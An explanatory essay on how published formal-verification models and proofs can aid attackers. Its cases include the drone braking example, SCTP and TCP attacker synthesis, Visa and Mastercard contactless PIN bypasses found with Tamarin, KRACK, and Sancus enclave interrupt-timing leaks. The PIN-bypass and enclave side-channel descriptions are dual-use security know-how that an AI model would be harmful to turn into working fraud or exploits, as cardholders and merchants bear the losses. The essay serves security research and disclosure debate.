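# Published Formal Specifications as an Aid to Attackers

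## What a verification model contains and how an attacker can search it

Formal verification uses mathematical proofs that a computer can check to show that a system behaves as its designers intend. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and network protocols. Besides a working program, a verification project produces a precise statement of what the system must do, a mathematical description of the system, the proofs, and a list of the assumptions behind them. Many projects publish all of this so that outsiders can check the safety claim. Attackers can download the same files and use them to look for failures on their own computers, at little expense and without the defender seeing.

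### A drone that has to stop in time

An invented drone can illustrate the parts of a verification model. It flies towards an airfield fence at 10 m/s. Its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 100/10). A sensor measures the distance to the fence, and the drone brakes as soon as the measured distance falls to 12 m.

A formal specification states, in a mathematical language, what a system must and must not do. The drone's specification is a single line stating that the true distance to the fence never falls below zero. A precise claim like this, which someone can prove or test, is called a property. Real specifications contain many properties, but few systems have a specification. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from a company that verifies software for clients, lists compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers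 and microkernels as systems suited to formal specification. The company spent several years trying to formalise the PDF format, but the result matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what anyone had agreed they should do.

The verification model is the mathematical description that the proof uses. For the drone, it contains the speed, the deceleration, the braking rule and a sensor whose reading may be inaccurate. The important assumption, which the proof takes as given, is that the sensor is never wrong by more than 2 m.

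In the proof, the drone brakes when the reading is 12 m. The error is at most 2 m, so the true distance at that moment is at least 10 m. Since the drone needs 10 m to stop, it stops at or before the fence.

The implementation, meaning the actual code and hardware, can differ from the model. Suppose the real drone reads its sensor only five times a second. The model leaves out the 2 m it travels between readings, so the drone can end up 2 m past the fence even without an attacker. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of software proofs, insist that a proof establishes properties of a model, and that whether the deployed system matches the model is a separate, empirical matter.

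If the sensor reads 3 m too high, the drone is only 9 m from the fence when the reading falls to 12 m, and it stops 1 m past the fence. The proof is still valid, but it applies only when the sensor error stays within the assumed limit. Anyone who has read the published assumption knows which condition to violate and how large an error is needed.

Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions into kinds. Operators can enforce some of them, such as a speed limiter set to 10 m/s. Others are hypotheses about hardware or the physical world, such as brakes that deliver 5 m/s², and others limit what an adversary can do. The 2 m bound is awkward because it is a claim about both hardware and adversaries. An engineer would probably take the figure from tests in which nobody interfered with the sensor, but the proof applies only if it also holds when somebody does. Row-hammer attacks have broken a hardware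 hypothesis in practice. Proofs about software commonly assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, and these attacks change cells without writing to them.

### How a program finds a failure

von Hippel (2025), in *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols*, describes two ways of getting from a model to a verdict. With a theorem prover, a person and a program build the argument together, which is flexible and often laborious. A model checker works alone but can handle only small, finite models. It takes a model and a property, and it returns either confirmation that every possible run of the model satisfies the property or one run that does not. That run is a counterexample: a sequence of steps that breaks the property.

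To make the drone simple enough for a model checker, an engineer could round distances to whole metres and allow the sensor any error from −2 to +2 m at each metre of the approach. In model-checking notation, the property is **G**(distance ≥ 0), where **G** means "always". The model checker checks every combination of errors and finds no run that ends past the fence.

If the engineer widens the range to 3 m either way, the check produces a counterexample. At 10 m from the fence the reading is 13 m, so the drone flies on. At 9 m the reading is 12 m, and the drone brakes but stops 1 m too late. The run also shows that the error need not be 3 m from the start, since 1 m is enough to prevent braking at 12 m from the fence and 2 m is enough at 11 m. The engineer can use the counterexample as a bug report, but it also gives an attacker the size, direction and timing of the disturbance.

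### Five things a release can give an attacker

A full release can give an attacker a flaw in the specification, the list of assumptions, the properties that nobody proved, a simulator for rehearsing attacks, and certificates that reveal safety margins.

A flaw in the specification can be as simple as an omitted case. The drone's rule covers every sensor reading but not a missing one. If the sensor returns nothing, one manufacturer's drone brakes and another's flies on, and both comply. *A Formal Analysis of SCTP* (Ginesin, von Hippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a real vulnerability of this type. SCTP is an internet protocol that, among other uses, carries data for applications such as Microsoft Teams and Discord. Its standard left open which identifying tag belonged in a certain rejection message. Some implementations used the valid tag, so an outsider who knew none of a connection's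 secrets could shut it down. Such a mistake is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary bug, because it can appear in every product whose programmers read the standard the same way.

The list of assumptions helps an attacker more directly. In 2009 the verification researcher Klein explained to a lay audience what his colleagues had proved about seL4, a small operating-system kernel. He said the proof eliminated 7,500 lines of C code as a concern and left the assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot quote him: "To attack any of these properties, this is where you would have to look." He meant this as advice to defenders, but it is equally useful to attackers. An attacker with the drone's files can skip the braking code and work on the sensor. Most attackers would have thought of the sensor anyway, but they would not have known the figure of 2 m.

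Readers can also see which properties were not proved, such as that the drone arrives. Someone who makes the sensor read far too short can halt the drone in mid-air without violating the proved property. Serious work has such gaps too. The seL4 researchers proved in 2012 that the kernel stops separate programs from passing information through stored data, but they left out signals passed through timing. They also warned in print that a leak might exist in some part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the type of processor that the proofs covered. Murray and van Oorschot do not claim that the warning led her to it, but it described the gap accurately enough to guide a search.

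An attacker who has the model can also test attacks in advance by changing several assumptions at once. A tailwind that adds half a metre per second increases the drone's stopping distance to about 11 m. Combined with a sensor error of exactly 2 m, which the proof allows, that puts the drone 1 m past the fence. An attacker who only read the list of assumptions might try to defeat the sensor outright and fail, but running the model would show that a little wind is enough.

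A certificate is checkable evidence that a property holds, and it is issued with a result. Suppose the operator issues one for each flight, stating how much sensor error the flight could absorb. At 8 m/s the drone stops in 6.4 m and could absorb an error of 5.6 m, while at 10 m/s it could absorb only 2 m. The certificates are true and useful to anyone worried about safety, but they also rank the flights by how easy they are to disrupt.

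### Searching for an attacker

An ordinary counterexample shows that a system can go wrong, but not necessarily that anyone could make it go wrong. *Automated Attacker Synthesis for Distributed Protocols* (von Hippel, Vick and colleagues, 2020) closes this gap by defining an attacker and giving a procedure to search for one. It starts from the idea that an attacker's goal is the negation of a property. For example, if the designer wants the drone to stay inside the fence at all times, the attacker wants it outside at least once.

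The setting has a target process P, a vulnerable process Q that an adversary might take over, and a property φ that holds as long as P and Q run together normally. (There may be several vulnerable processes, but one is enough here.) An attacker is a process that replaces Q, has the same inputs and outputs, and gives the combined system at least one run in which φ fails. Two restrictions keep the result realistic. The attacker must be deterministic, so that a programmer could turn it into working code, and it may only send and receive messages, so it cannot simply set φ to false.

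Von Hippel and colleagues check all candidate attackers at once by replacing Q with a "daisy", a process with a single state that can send or receive any message on Q's interface at any time. The daisy can do anything an attacker could do. They then run an ordinary model checker on P and the daisy together. If the checker finds no violation, no attacker exists. If it finds one, their procedure extracts the daisy's actions from that run and converts them into a program. They proved that every attacker the method produces breaks the property in the model (soundness) and that the method finds an attacker whenever the model admits one (completeness).

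For the drone, P is the aircraft with its braking rule and Q is the sensor. If the interface allows readings to be off by up to 2 m, the search shows that no attacker exists. If it allows 3 m, the search returns the run described earlier, in the form of a small program that feeds the drone false distances. Defenders can use the same procedure to find out how capable an attacker would have to be.

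The team built the method into a free tool, Korg, and tested it on the routines by which TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, opens and closes a connection. On a 2018 quad-core machine with 16 GB of memory, Korg took an average of 0.32 and 0.45 seconds per distinct attacker for two of the properties, and about 15 minutes for a third. All the attackers matched known attacks or known bugs, so the experiment showed that Korg was fast and reliable but found no new holes in TCP. The model was also simplified, leaving out TCP's message sequence numbers, which an attacker on a real network would have to guess.

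SCTP was a harder test of the method. Ginesin and colleagues wrote ten properties and confirmed with a model checker that their model satisfied all ten without an attacker. They then added four kinds of adversary, from an outsider who cannot read the traffic to one who controls the whole channel, and Korg found fourteen attacks, including the connection-closing vulnerability. After they added the official repair to the model, that attack disappeared and Korg found no new ones. In the talk *From Natural Language to Verified Systems*, co-author Nita-Rotaru (2025) cautions that this result covers only the properties they considered. The repair could still have introduced a vulnerability that none of the ten properties covers.

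The SCTP team had no published model to start from. They read the standards closely, consulted the standards' lead author, who became a co-author of the study, and wrote the model and the properties themselves before they could start the automatic search. Researchers who attacked payment cards also had to build their model from a public standard. A developer who releases a finished verification model has already done this slow, expert work, so an attacker can start with the search.

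### Searching at home and probing a live system

Local search means looking for failures on one's own copy of the model or code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes an April 2026 experiment that gives an idea of how many trials this allows. A programmer had an AI agent test lean-zip, a file-compression library written in Lean, a language in which programmers can also write machine-checked proofs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs and check for crashes. They made 105,823,818 trials in about 19 hours, or about 1,500 a second. Someone sending one request a second to a live service would need more than three years to make as many.

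An attacker who tests on a private copy also avoids alerting the operator. Crashes on the live service leave traces, and a defender who sees the first few can block the source or repair the fault. The private copy is an even greater advantage with the drone, because each live trial requires a flight near a real fence. One suspicious approach might persuade the operator to move the braking point from 12 m to 15 m, which would ruin the attacker's plan.

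Searching the model locally spares the attacker a long run of failures on the real system, but the attacker still has to try the attack there at least once. Every difference between the model and the implementation, such as TCP's sequence numbers, lowers the odds that the rehearsed attack will work.

The lean-zip trial also suggests how proofs affect the search. The agent found no memory faults in the code that Lean had compiled from the library. It found one fault in a part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and one in Lean's own runtime, the supporting software that every Lean proof relies on. The agent found both without the theorems and documentation, which the programmer had removed beforehand. A reader of the full release could have shortlisted both places before the first trial, although "the runtime" narrows the search much less than the name of a faulty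 function would. The proof checker belongs on that list too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, present up to version 4.33.1, that let a bogus proof pass as checked.

### Why designers publish anyway

Keeping the files secret would deny attackers this help. Relying on attackers not knowing how a system works is called security through obscurity, and cryptographers have argued against it since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military ciphers, the second being that a cipher system should not need secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is known. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, restated it in 1949 as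 "the enemy knows the system". One practical reason for the principle is that people can buy a device and take it apart, or bribe somebody who built it. Another is that an owner can replace a leaked key far more easily than a leaked design.

Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computing in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calling it open design. In a passage that Shostack reproduces in *Friday Star Wars*, they argue that protection should depend on keys or passwords and never on an attacker's ignorance. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a "skeptical user" can judge whether it is good enough.

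Sceptical users matter more for a verified system than for most, because "proved secure" means nothing until one knows what was proved and under which assumptions. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words like "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ explained why the proofs don't guarantee this. Anyone could correct the exaggeration because the theorem and its assumptions were public. If the developers had kept them private, buyers would have had only the exaggerated claims to rely on.

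Publishing a specification makes it possible to check, but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it. Few customers will spend that long, though an attacker with a valuable target might.

Kerckhoffs's principle also applies less directly to the drone than to a cipher, because the drone has no key. Its tolerance of 2 m depends on the braking point and the brakes, so the operator cannot change it as quickly as a stolen password. To satisfy the principle, the drone would have to stay inside the fence even when the attacker knows the tolerance. Braking at 15 m would allow for sensor errors of up to 5 m, but it would take away three more metres of usable airspace along the fence and would not stop attackers who can cause larger errors.

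## Payment cards: a public standard turned into a searchable model

Payment cards have keys, and anyone can read the standard that governs them. EMV, named after its founders Europay, Mastercard and Visa, dates from the mid-1990s, and by 2020 more than 9 billion cards used it. The standard is over 2,000 pages of prose in several books that refer to one another, and a model checker can't search prose. In *The EMV Standard*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2020) rewrote it in a form that a model checker can search, and found a way to pay for expensive goods with a stolen Visa card without knowing its PIN.

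### What a card proves, and to whom

A contactless payment involves the card, the merchant's terminal and the bank that issued the card. The card produces a digital signature for the terminal, which the terminal can check with public keys. It also produces a message authentication code, or MAC, for the bank. A MAC is a short string that can't be computed without a secret key, which the card and the bank share. The terminal doesn't have that key, so it forwards the MAC without being able to check it.

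The signature and the MAC each protect only the data included in them. Anyone between the card and the terminal can change data that neither includes without being noticed, and contactless cards make it easier to get into that position because their messages travel by radio. Visa's and Mastercard's variants of the contactless protocol put different data into the signature and the MAC, and in some modes the terminal skips the signature.

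The PIN also determines who pays for fraud. Under EMV's liability rules, the customer bears the loss from a disputed payment if somebody entered the PIN, and the merchant bears it if somebody signed on paper.

In 2010 Murdoch and colleagues showed that EMV did not protect the message in which a card confirms a PIN, so an attacker could supply that message himself. Criminals probably used this flaw in France and Belgium in 2010 and 2011 to steal about €600,000. De Ruiter and Poll then modelled part of the standard, condensing over 700 pages into 370 lines of code, but their search missed the flaw. The attack needs a card that will continue without receiving a request to check the PIN, but in their model the terminal always sent that request and the card always waited for it.

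### Writing the model for Tamarin

Basin and colleagues spent more than six months of full-time work on the standard and its model. Some passages in the standard were ambiguous, so they also compared the text with logs of over 30 real payments.

They wrote the model for Tamarin, a model checker built for cryptographic protocols. The user describes each role (here card, terminal and bank) as a set of rules. A rule lists what must be true before a step, a label to enter in the record of the run, and what is true afterwards. A small example from the paper is

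[In(m)] —[SentHash(A, m)]→ [State1(A, m), Out(h(m))]

If a message m is on the network, party A receives it, stores it and sends its hash h(m), a fixed-length fingerprint. The label in the middle records that A did so. The contactless model has 60 rules like this one.

Tamarin's built-in attacker can read, block, change and insert any message on the channels he controls, but cannot break the cryptography. The EMV model gives him control of the channel between card and terminal, and treats the channel between terminal and bank as secure. It also assumes that random numbers are unpredictable. Some real terminals have generated predictable ones, a flaw that a search of this model could not have revealed.

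The first property in the EMV study reads, for any transaction t,

TerminalAccepts(t) ⇒ not BankDeclines(t)

with an exception for runs in which the attacker has taken over one of the honest parties. The second property requires that whenever a terminal accepts a payment, the card (and the bank, if the terminal consulted it) took part in that same payment and agrees on its details, including the card number and the method of verifying the cardholder. The third requires the same agreement whenever the bank accepts. The team also checked that an honest payment can finish at all, since a model in which nobody ever manages to pay would satisfy all three.

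Tamarin then searches for a run that breaks a property, as the drone's model checker did, but it isn't limited to small, finite models and can reason about any number of simultaneous payments. As a result, the search may never finish. *Robbing the Bank with a Model Checker* (Basin, 2024) lists running out of time or memory as a third possible result, besides an attack or a proof.

EMV lets cards and terminals combine many options, so the team generated 40 configurations, 24 for cards inserted in a slot and 16 for contactless cards, and assessed each one separately. Only three of the 24 slot configurations satisfied all the main properties.

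### The field that nothing protected

Three of Visa's four contactless configurations failed. The most serious failure affected payments large enough to require a PIN, in a mode that terminals commonly used. The card sends a field specifying how the terminal should verify the cardholder. In Tamarin's counterexample, the card's field specifies a PIN, but the terminal receives a value indicating that the customer has already confirmed the payment on a phone, for instance with a fingerprint. Neither the signature nor the MAC covers this field in this mode, so the terminal and the bank both accept the payment.

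The agreement property fails because the card and the terminal complete the same payment with different records of the verification method. After months of preparation, analyzing this configuration took 90 seconds on a server.

The same trick did not work against Mastercard's protocol, which includes the corresponding information in the MAC. The bank would therefore decline a payment if someone had changed that information.

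A counterexample found in a model may not work in a real shop, so the researchers wrote an Android app and tried it with their own Visa cards, paying for everything they bought. It worked for several payments above the PIN limit, including one of about $190 in a staffed store, where the cashier saw what looked like an ordinary phone payment. The researchers concluded that the PIN is "useless" in Visa contactless transactions.

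In 2019 Galloway and Yunusov had already demonstrated a similar bypass at a hackers' conference, using small circuit boards wired together. Their version also changed a message from the terminal to the card. Tamarin did not find that attack because the model followed the general part of the public standard, under which the MAC covers the terminal's message. Tests on real cards showed that Visa's proprietary version of the MAC did not stop the change.

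### A flaw that costs the merchant

The search also found a violation of the first property. Some terminals accept small payments offline and send the details to the bank later. Older signature methods don't cover the MAC, so an attacker can alter it on its way to the terminal and the signature will still be valid. The terminal then accepts the payment. When the bank finds that the MAC is wrong, it declines to pay, but the customer has already left with the goods.

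Basin and colleagues did not try this attack in a shop because that would have meant stealing from the shopkeeper. They also doubted that it would appeal to criminals, since the sums are small and a thief using his own card would eventually have to answer to his bank. None of the roughly 30 payments they made was completed offline. The finding therefore describes what the standard allows, and how many terminals are vulnerable is unknown.

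### Repairs that a computer could check

One Visa configuration for high-value payments had passed every test. It requires the card's signature, and the signature covers the field that the attack changes. Making terminals always request and verify that signature would fix the PIN flaw. To fix the merchant's problem, either terminals can send every payment to the bank immediately, or the card can include the MAC in the data it signs.

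Tamarin verified these repairs against all the properties in the study. Only the last option would change the standard and the cards. The others need a software update on terminals, which is cheaper than replacing cards. However, the team tried more than ten live terminals, and none used the safe configuration.

The team told Visa about both flaws on 30 April 2020. About sixteen months later, The Record's *Academics bypass PINs for Mastercard and Maestro contactless payments* (2021) reported that Visa appeared not to have dealt with the PIN bypass. Visa had not answered the reporter's questions in 2020 or 2021.

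### Assumptions that real terminals broke

The proofs for Mastercard held in the model, but the model had no run in which a terminal treats a card as a Visa card and the payment still reaches Mastercard's network. Experiments showed that this could happen. The identifier that indicates a card's brand to the terminal was not cryptographically protected, so an attacker could make the terminal follow Visa's rules for a Mastercard and then use the Visa flaw. In *Card Brand Mixup Attack*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2021) report a payment of over $400 with a Maestro debit card, a Mastercard brand. They extended the model to include such payments and used it to check their repairs.

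Mastercard responded quickly by checking on its own network whether the card number matches the announced brand, which stopped the researchers' attack. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on contactless cards, Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025) point out that this check left the identifier unprotected. Two years after Mastercard's change, a new attack used the same identifier to make Maestro cards pass for ordinary Mastercards.

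That attack relied on a second gap. The 2020 model assumed, as formal models usually do, that a terminal stops when a cryptographic check fails. In *Inducing Authentication Failures to Bypass Credit Card PINs*, Basin, Schaller and Toro-Pozo (2023) found that Mastercard's rules don't always require this. If the card refers to a certificate authority that the terminal doesn't know, the terminal can continue without verifying the signature and rely on the bank's check of the MAC. But only the signature protects the list of verification methods that the card supports, so an attacker who provokes the failure can remove the PIN from the list.

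They bypassed the PIN in nine payments of up to 500 Swiss francs, using five cards from two banks. A person noticed the problem first, without using Tamarin. The slides for the conference talk by Basin and colleagues cite a "suspicious pseudo-code fragment" on page 255 of one of the public EMV books and a related rule on page 435. The team then added a rule to the 2020 model that lets the terminal continue after the failed lookup and made a few smaller changes, after which Tamarin also found the attack.

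The fix is to refuse any payment in which the signature check has failed. The card, the terminal, the bank or the payment network could each enforce this to some extent. The team preferred the network, since there are billions of cards and only a handful of networks, and informed Mastercard in January 2022. It is unclear whether the standard already recommends a terminal setting that would have blocked the attack. The 2023 paper says it does, but the 2025 survey, which shares two of its authors, finds no such recommendation.

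In 2022 Radu and colleagues also built on the Visa work. They made payments from a locked iPhone by combining the two known Visa bypasses with an Apple Pay feature for public transport. Hofmeier and colleagues explain that Mastercard payments had an extra safeguard, because the signed data includes the merchant's line of business, which prevents a shop from posing as a railway. Apple proposed that Visa make a similar check.

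EMV's owners have since written a new version of the contactless protocol that should eventually replace the separate variants. Basin reports that his group and a member of the EMV consortium verified it during standardisation, before the public could obtain such cards. They found secure configurations and some insecure ones, and banks can now choose among them before issuing cards.

### What releasing the model added

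The 2020 team did not release its app, which would work in a shop. It did put its proofs and models on GitHub, and the models were the part of the work that had taken six months.

An attacker would gain little by rerunning the models, because the paper already lists the verdict for every configuration. To find something new, he would have to change a model, and the released files show where a change might reveal an attack. Both later attacks relied on behavior the 2020 model did not allow. In one, a payment took an unexpected route, and in the other, a terminal carried on after a failed check. A reader who knew Tamarin and suspected that real terminals did this could have added it to the model in much less time than it takes to model EMV from scratch.

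He could also have tested the idea in Tamarin without being noticed, which the researchers could not do in shops. A terminal company locked three of their accounts, probably because of failed payments while they were adjusting the app, and some of their cards stopped working on that company's terminals. But tests in Tamarin could not have replaced live ones, because several outcomes depended on banks' private checks that no model contained. Tamarin also does not turn its counterexample into working code, whereas the attacker synthesis described earlier does so within its own models.

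The benefit to defenders is easier to document. Each later study started from the existing model, as did the analysis of the new protocol. The proof for the 2023 repair took hardly any new work because, if terminals refuse payments whose signature check has failed, the assumption of the 2020 proof is true again and its conclusion applies. The same people built the model and found the attacks, so there is no direct evidence of whether the model helped hostile readers. On balance, the release probably helped defenders more, mainly because a repair has to hold in every configuration, while an attack has to work in only one.

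### A Wi-Fi proof that stopped short

In October 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens published key reinstallation attacks (KRACK) against WPA2, the protocol that then protected most Wi-Fi networks. Researchers had already proved parts of WPA2 secure. KRACK made a device reinstall an encryption key it was already using, which reset counters that must never repeat under the same key and exposed the device's traffic.

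Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* explains that the proofs were still correct, because they didn't cover the behaviour that the attack exploited. The standard was imprecise about when a device should install the key, and manufacturers filled the gap in different ways. All of their choices gave working Wi-Fi, so ordinary use didn't reveal a problem, but some made the attack much more damaging.

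Galois advises using a proof to identify where one need not look for flaws. A careful searcher would start with the WPA2 proofs and examine whatever they left out, much as Klein advised for seL4. Galois says only that Vanhoef and Piessens understood the proofs well enough to explain why the proofs had missed the flaw, not that the proofs led them to it.

The Wi-Fi standard was harder to access than EMV. The IEEE, the engineering body that publishes it, kept its standards behind a paywall, and Galois argues that this discourages scientists from examining them. A fee is a minor obstacle for a criminal who expects to profit, but it may well deter an academic who is only curious. When He and Mitchell formally examined an early version of WPA2, they found a problem, and their work led to an improvement in the standard.

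### Did publication cause the harm?

The best evidence that publication helped attackers comes from the oldest case. Murdoch and colleagues published their PIN flaw in May 2010, and the thefts in France and Belgium took place in 2010 and 2011. The forensic team that later examined the evidence titled its paper *When organized crime applies academic results*. If the title is right, the thieves learned from researchers' description of a finished attack. Nobody has shown that they used the public standard or the formal models.

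There is less evidence of criminal use for the attacks of 2020 to 2023. In their history of EMV attacks, Basin and colleagues mention criminal use only of the 2010 flaw. This is weak evidence that the later attacks went unused, because banks rarely publish such data and a payment with a bypassed PIN can look like a normal phone payment.

Keeping the standard secret would have been difficult anyway, because thousands of banks issue EMV cards and anyone with a card and a terminal can observe the messages that pass between the two. Galloway and Yunusov found their bypass by experiment. The parts of the system that companies kept private were no sounder than the public ones, since Visa's proprietary MAC did not protect a message that, according to the public standard, it should have protected. TETRA, a radio standard whose makers kept its algorithms secret, is a larger-scale test of secrecy.

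Secrecy did help one bank, whose fraud detection blocked the 2023 attack. Its engineers would not tell the researchers what had triggered the block. They did say that they had tuned the system after other PIN bypasses were published, so the secret rule was a response to public research.

Publication also couldn't force a company to act. Mastercard repaired its network within months of hearing about the brand mix-up, but the 2023 paper still listed Visa's flaw as unpatched three years after the first report. During that time thieves could read how the bypass worked, which is a real harm, but cardholders could read it too. If a bank insisted that only someone with the PIN could have made a payment, the customer could now point to a published experiment that showed otherwise. Basin and colleagues argued that banks should no longer be able to pass such losses on to customers.

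## Sancus: comparing a published proof with the real processor

The researchers who attacked payment cards spent months turning a public standard into a model before they could search it for flaws. The designers of Sancus, a small processor for embedded devices, published a finished model, a security proof and the hardware's source code. Anyone could compare the model with the source code and look for places where the processor does something the model rules out.

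Sancus extends the MSP430, a 16-bit microprocessor from Texas Instruments, to isolate pieces of code called enclaves. Each enclave has a code section and a data section. The processor lets only the enclave's own code read or write its data, and other software can enter the code only at one fixed address. An enclave could, for example, check passwords on a device whose operating system an attacker has taken over.

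### How an interrupt can leak a password

An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor pause its current program and run other code, called the interrupt handler. The original Sancus ignored interrupts while an enclave was running, so an enclave stuck in an endless loop could freeze the whole device. Allowing interrupts is risky because an attacker who controls the operating system can choose when they arrive and what the handler does.

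*Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (Busi, Noorman and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the risk with an enclave that compares a user's password with a stored one. Each instruction takes a fixed number of clock cycles. The check takes 18 cycles if the password is right and 16 if it is wrong, so anyone with a precise timer can tell the result. The programmer can close this leak by padding the shorter path with two one-cycle instructions that do nothing.

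Interrupts reopen the timing leak. The processor finishes its current instruction before it starts the interrupt handler, and the instruction just after the comparison takes four cycles if the password is right and one if it is wrong. An attacker who times an interrupt to arrive during that instruction sees the handler start three cycles later when the password is right.

The designers address this by making the processor wait. If it always starts the handler 6 cycles after the interrupt arrives, then with the right password it finishes the four-cycle instruction and waits 2 cycles, and with the wrong one it finishes the one-cycle instruction and waits 5. After the handler returns, the attacker can still time the rest of the enclave's work, which takes 1 cycle with the right password and 4 with the wrong one. So the processor waits again before it resumes the enclave, for 4 cycles with the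 right password and 1 with the wrong one, and both paths end 5 cycles after the handler returns. Further rules deal with interrupts that arrive during the waiting, which would otherwise let an attacker count the enclave's instructions.

### What the proof claims

The designers proved a property with the name full abstraction. They wrote two models of Sancus, H without interrupts and L with them. Two enclaves M and M′ are indistinguishable in a model (written ≃) if no attacker program in that model can tell them apart. The theorem says that for every pair of enclaves

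M ≃H M′ ⇔ M ≃L M′

Under the theorem, if an attacker without interrupts cannot tell apart two copies of the password checker that differ only in the stored password, then an attacker with interrupts cannot either. This does not guarantee that enclaves keep their secrets, since the unpadded checker leaks in both models. But it means that a programmer who has made an enclave safe without interrupts does not have to worry about them.

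The designers had to restrict what enclaves can do before the theorem would hold. For example, suppose one enclave always returns 0, and another reads the same location in outside memory twice and returns the difference. Without interrupts, both always return 0. But an attacker who interrupts the second enclave between its two reads can change the value and tell the two enclaves apart. The model therefore forbids enclaves to access outside memory. It also forbids them to switch interrupts on or off, and forbids the interrupt handler to re-enter an interrupted enclave. Work on the proof also showed, before anyone built the hardware that way, that saving an interrupted enclave's registers in the enclave's own memory would have broken the theorem.

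The model contains only one enclave and assumes that no instruction takes longer than 6 cycles. According to Van Bulck's (2024) slides in *Beyond the Surface*, the rules of the two models fill about 35 pages, and the designers did the proof on paper, without a program to check it.

### Searching the gap by hand

Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, attacked the interruptible version of Sancus and a second system, VRASED, which combines hardware and software for remote attestation. Remote attestation lets a distant party check what software a device is running. Both systems were open source and had published proofs. The team found numerous attacks on the implementations, each of which falsified a property that the designers had proved.

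For Sancus they worked by hand, looking for behaviour that would invalidate the assumptions of the model. They found seven mismatches.

| What the proof relies on | What the processor did |
|---|---|
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One instruction took 7 |
| Each instruction has a fixed duration | The first instruction after an interrupt took an extra cycle |
| An interrupted enclave resumes once | An attacker could resume it several times |
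| The interrupt handler cannot restart the enclave | It could |
| There is one enclave | Software could create several |
| Enclaves cannot access outside memory | They could |
| Enclaves cannot change how interrupts behave | They could |

The seven-cycle instruction moves a value between two places in the enclave's code memory. It works correctly, so a programmer who noticed its duration would have no reason to report a bug. But the processor is meant to start every handler after six cycles, and it cannot do so if the current instruction needs seven. The extra cycle lets an attacker tell when the enclave is executing that instruction.

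Besides mismatches, Bognar and colleagues list two other root causes: attacker abilities that the model leaves out and errors of deduction. Their most original attack uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets a peripheral read and write memory without going through the processor. When the peripheral and the processor try to access the same memory in the same cycle, one has to wait, and the delay can reveal what the enclave is doing. The Sancus model cannot express this because its input-output device can exchange data with the processor and raise interrupts but cannot access memory directly.

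An error of deduction is a gap in the argument. In the drone example, this would mean proving that the brakes need 10 m and that the sensor errs by at most 2 m, then declaring the fence safe without checking where the drone starts to brake. Nobody had yet faulted the Sancus proof in 2022, so the errors of this kind presumably concern VRASED. VRASED's designers had used a tool to extract a model of its core hardware directly from the source code. That makes a mismatch between the model and the core hardware less likely, but it cannot add an attacker the model leaves out or fix the reasoning that connects the parts.

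Van Bulck later counted more than 16 mismatches and omissions across the two systems. His count may include two mismatches in Sancus that a different team found in 2024 with an automatic tool.

### Letting a program do the comparison

*Bridging the Gap* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2024) presents ALVIE, a tool for finding mismatches between the proof and the processor without reading the hardware code. ALVIE runs experiments on the processor, builds a model from the results, and checks whether interrupts reveal anything new.

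The user first describes an enclave and two attackers as patterns of permitted actions. The basic attacker can start the enclave, time it, and read the registers and outside memory. The advanced attacker can also schedule interrupts to the exact cycle and try to enter or resume the enclave at the wrong moment. The enclave contains a secret s that is either 0 or 1, and it branches on that secret. Busi and colleagues chose branches that take equally long and perform the same steps in a different order, so that the basic attacker should learn nothing. The property is

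basic[T(0)] ≡ basic[T(1)] ⇒ advanced[T(0)] ≡ advanced[T(1)]

where T(s) is the enclave and ≡ means that the attacker observes the same thing. This is one direction of the designers' theorem, applied to a chosen family of enclaves.

ALVIE then learns four models, one for each combination of attacker and secret. Each is a finite-state machine, a diagram of states in which every action leads to a next state and an observable result. The learning program sends sequences of actions to the processor, records the results and proposes a diagram. It tests the proposal on random sequences, and if the diagram mispredicts one, it revises the diagram and tests again. The r-th round of testing uses

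(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + r ln 2)

sequences, rounded up, where ε is the error rate that the user will tolerate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. The team set both to 0.01, which means 530 sequences in the first round and about 69 more in each later one.

In the last step, a model checker compares the diagrams. For a deliberately leaky practice enclave, they differ in one place, where the attacker's timer reads 12 if the secret is 0 and 5 if it is 1. ALVIE returns such differences as counterexamples and can also turn them into working programs, as Korg, the tool that synthesises attackers for network protocols, does. The developers can rerun these programs on later versions of the processor.

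On the original processor, ALVIE rediscovered six of the seven mismatches. It missed the one involving several enclaves because it could not yet create more than one. The easiest of the six to follow involves access to memory outside the enclave. Both branches of the test enclave write the number 42 to memory the attacker can read, but one does so an instruction earlier. By the time the enclave finishes, 42 is there either way, but an attacker who interrupts at the right moment sees it only if the enclave took the branch that writes earlier.

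ALVIE also checked the patches. Each of the six attacks worked on every version before its patch and failed on every version after it.

### Two new attacks on the repaired processor

ALVIE still found a difference on the latest version, in which the processor resets if an enclave tries to access outside memory or orders a reset itself. If both branches end in a reset, an attacker without interrupts cannot measure when it happened and learns nothing. The advanced attacker schedules an interrupt for the first instruction after the branch. In one branch, that instruction causes the reset, so the interrupt handler never runs. In the other, it does nothing for one cycle, and the handler runs before the reset. The attacker learns the secret from whether the handler ran.

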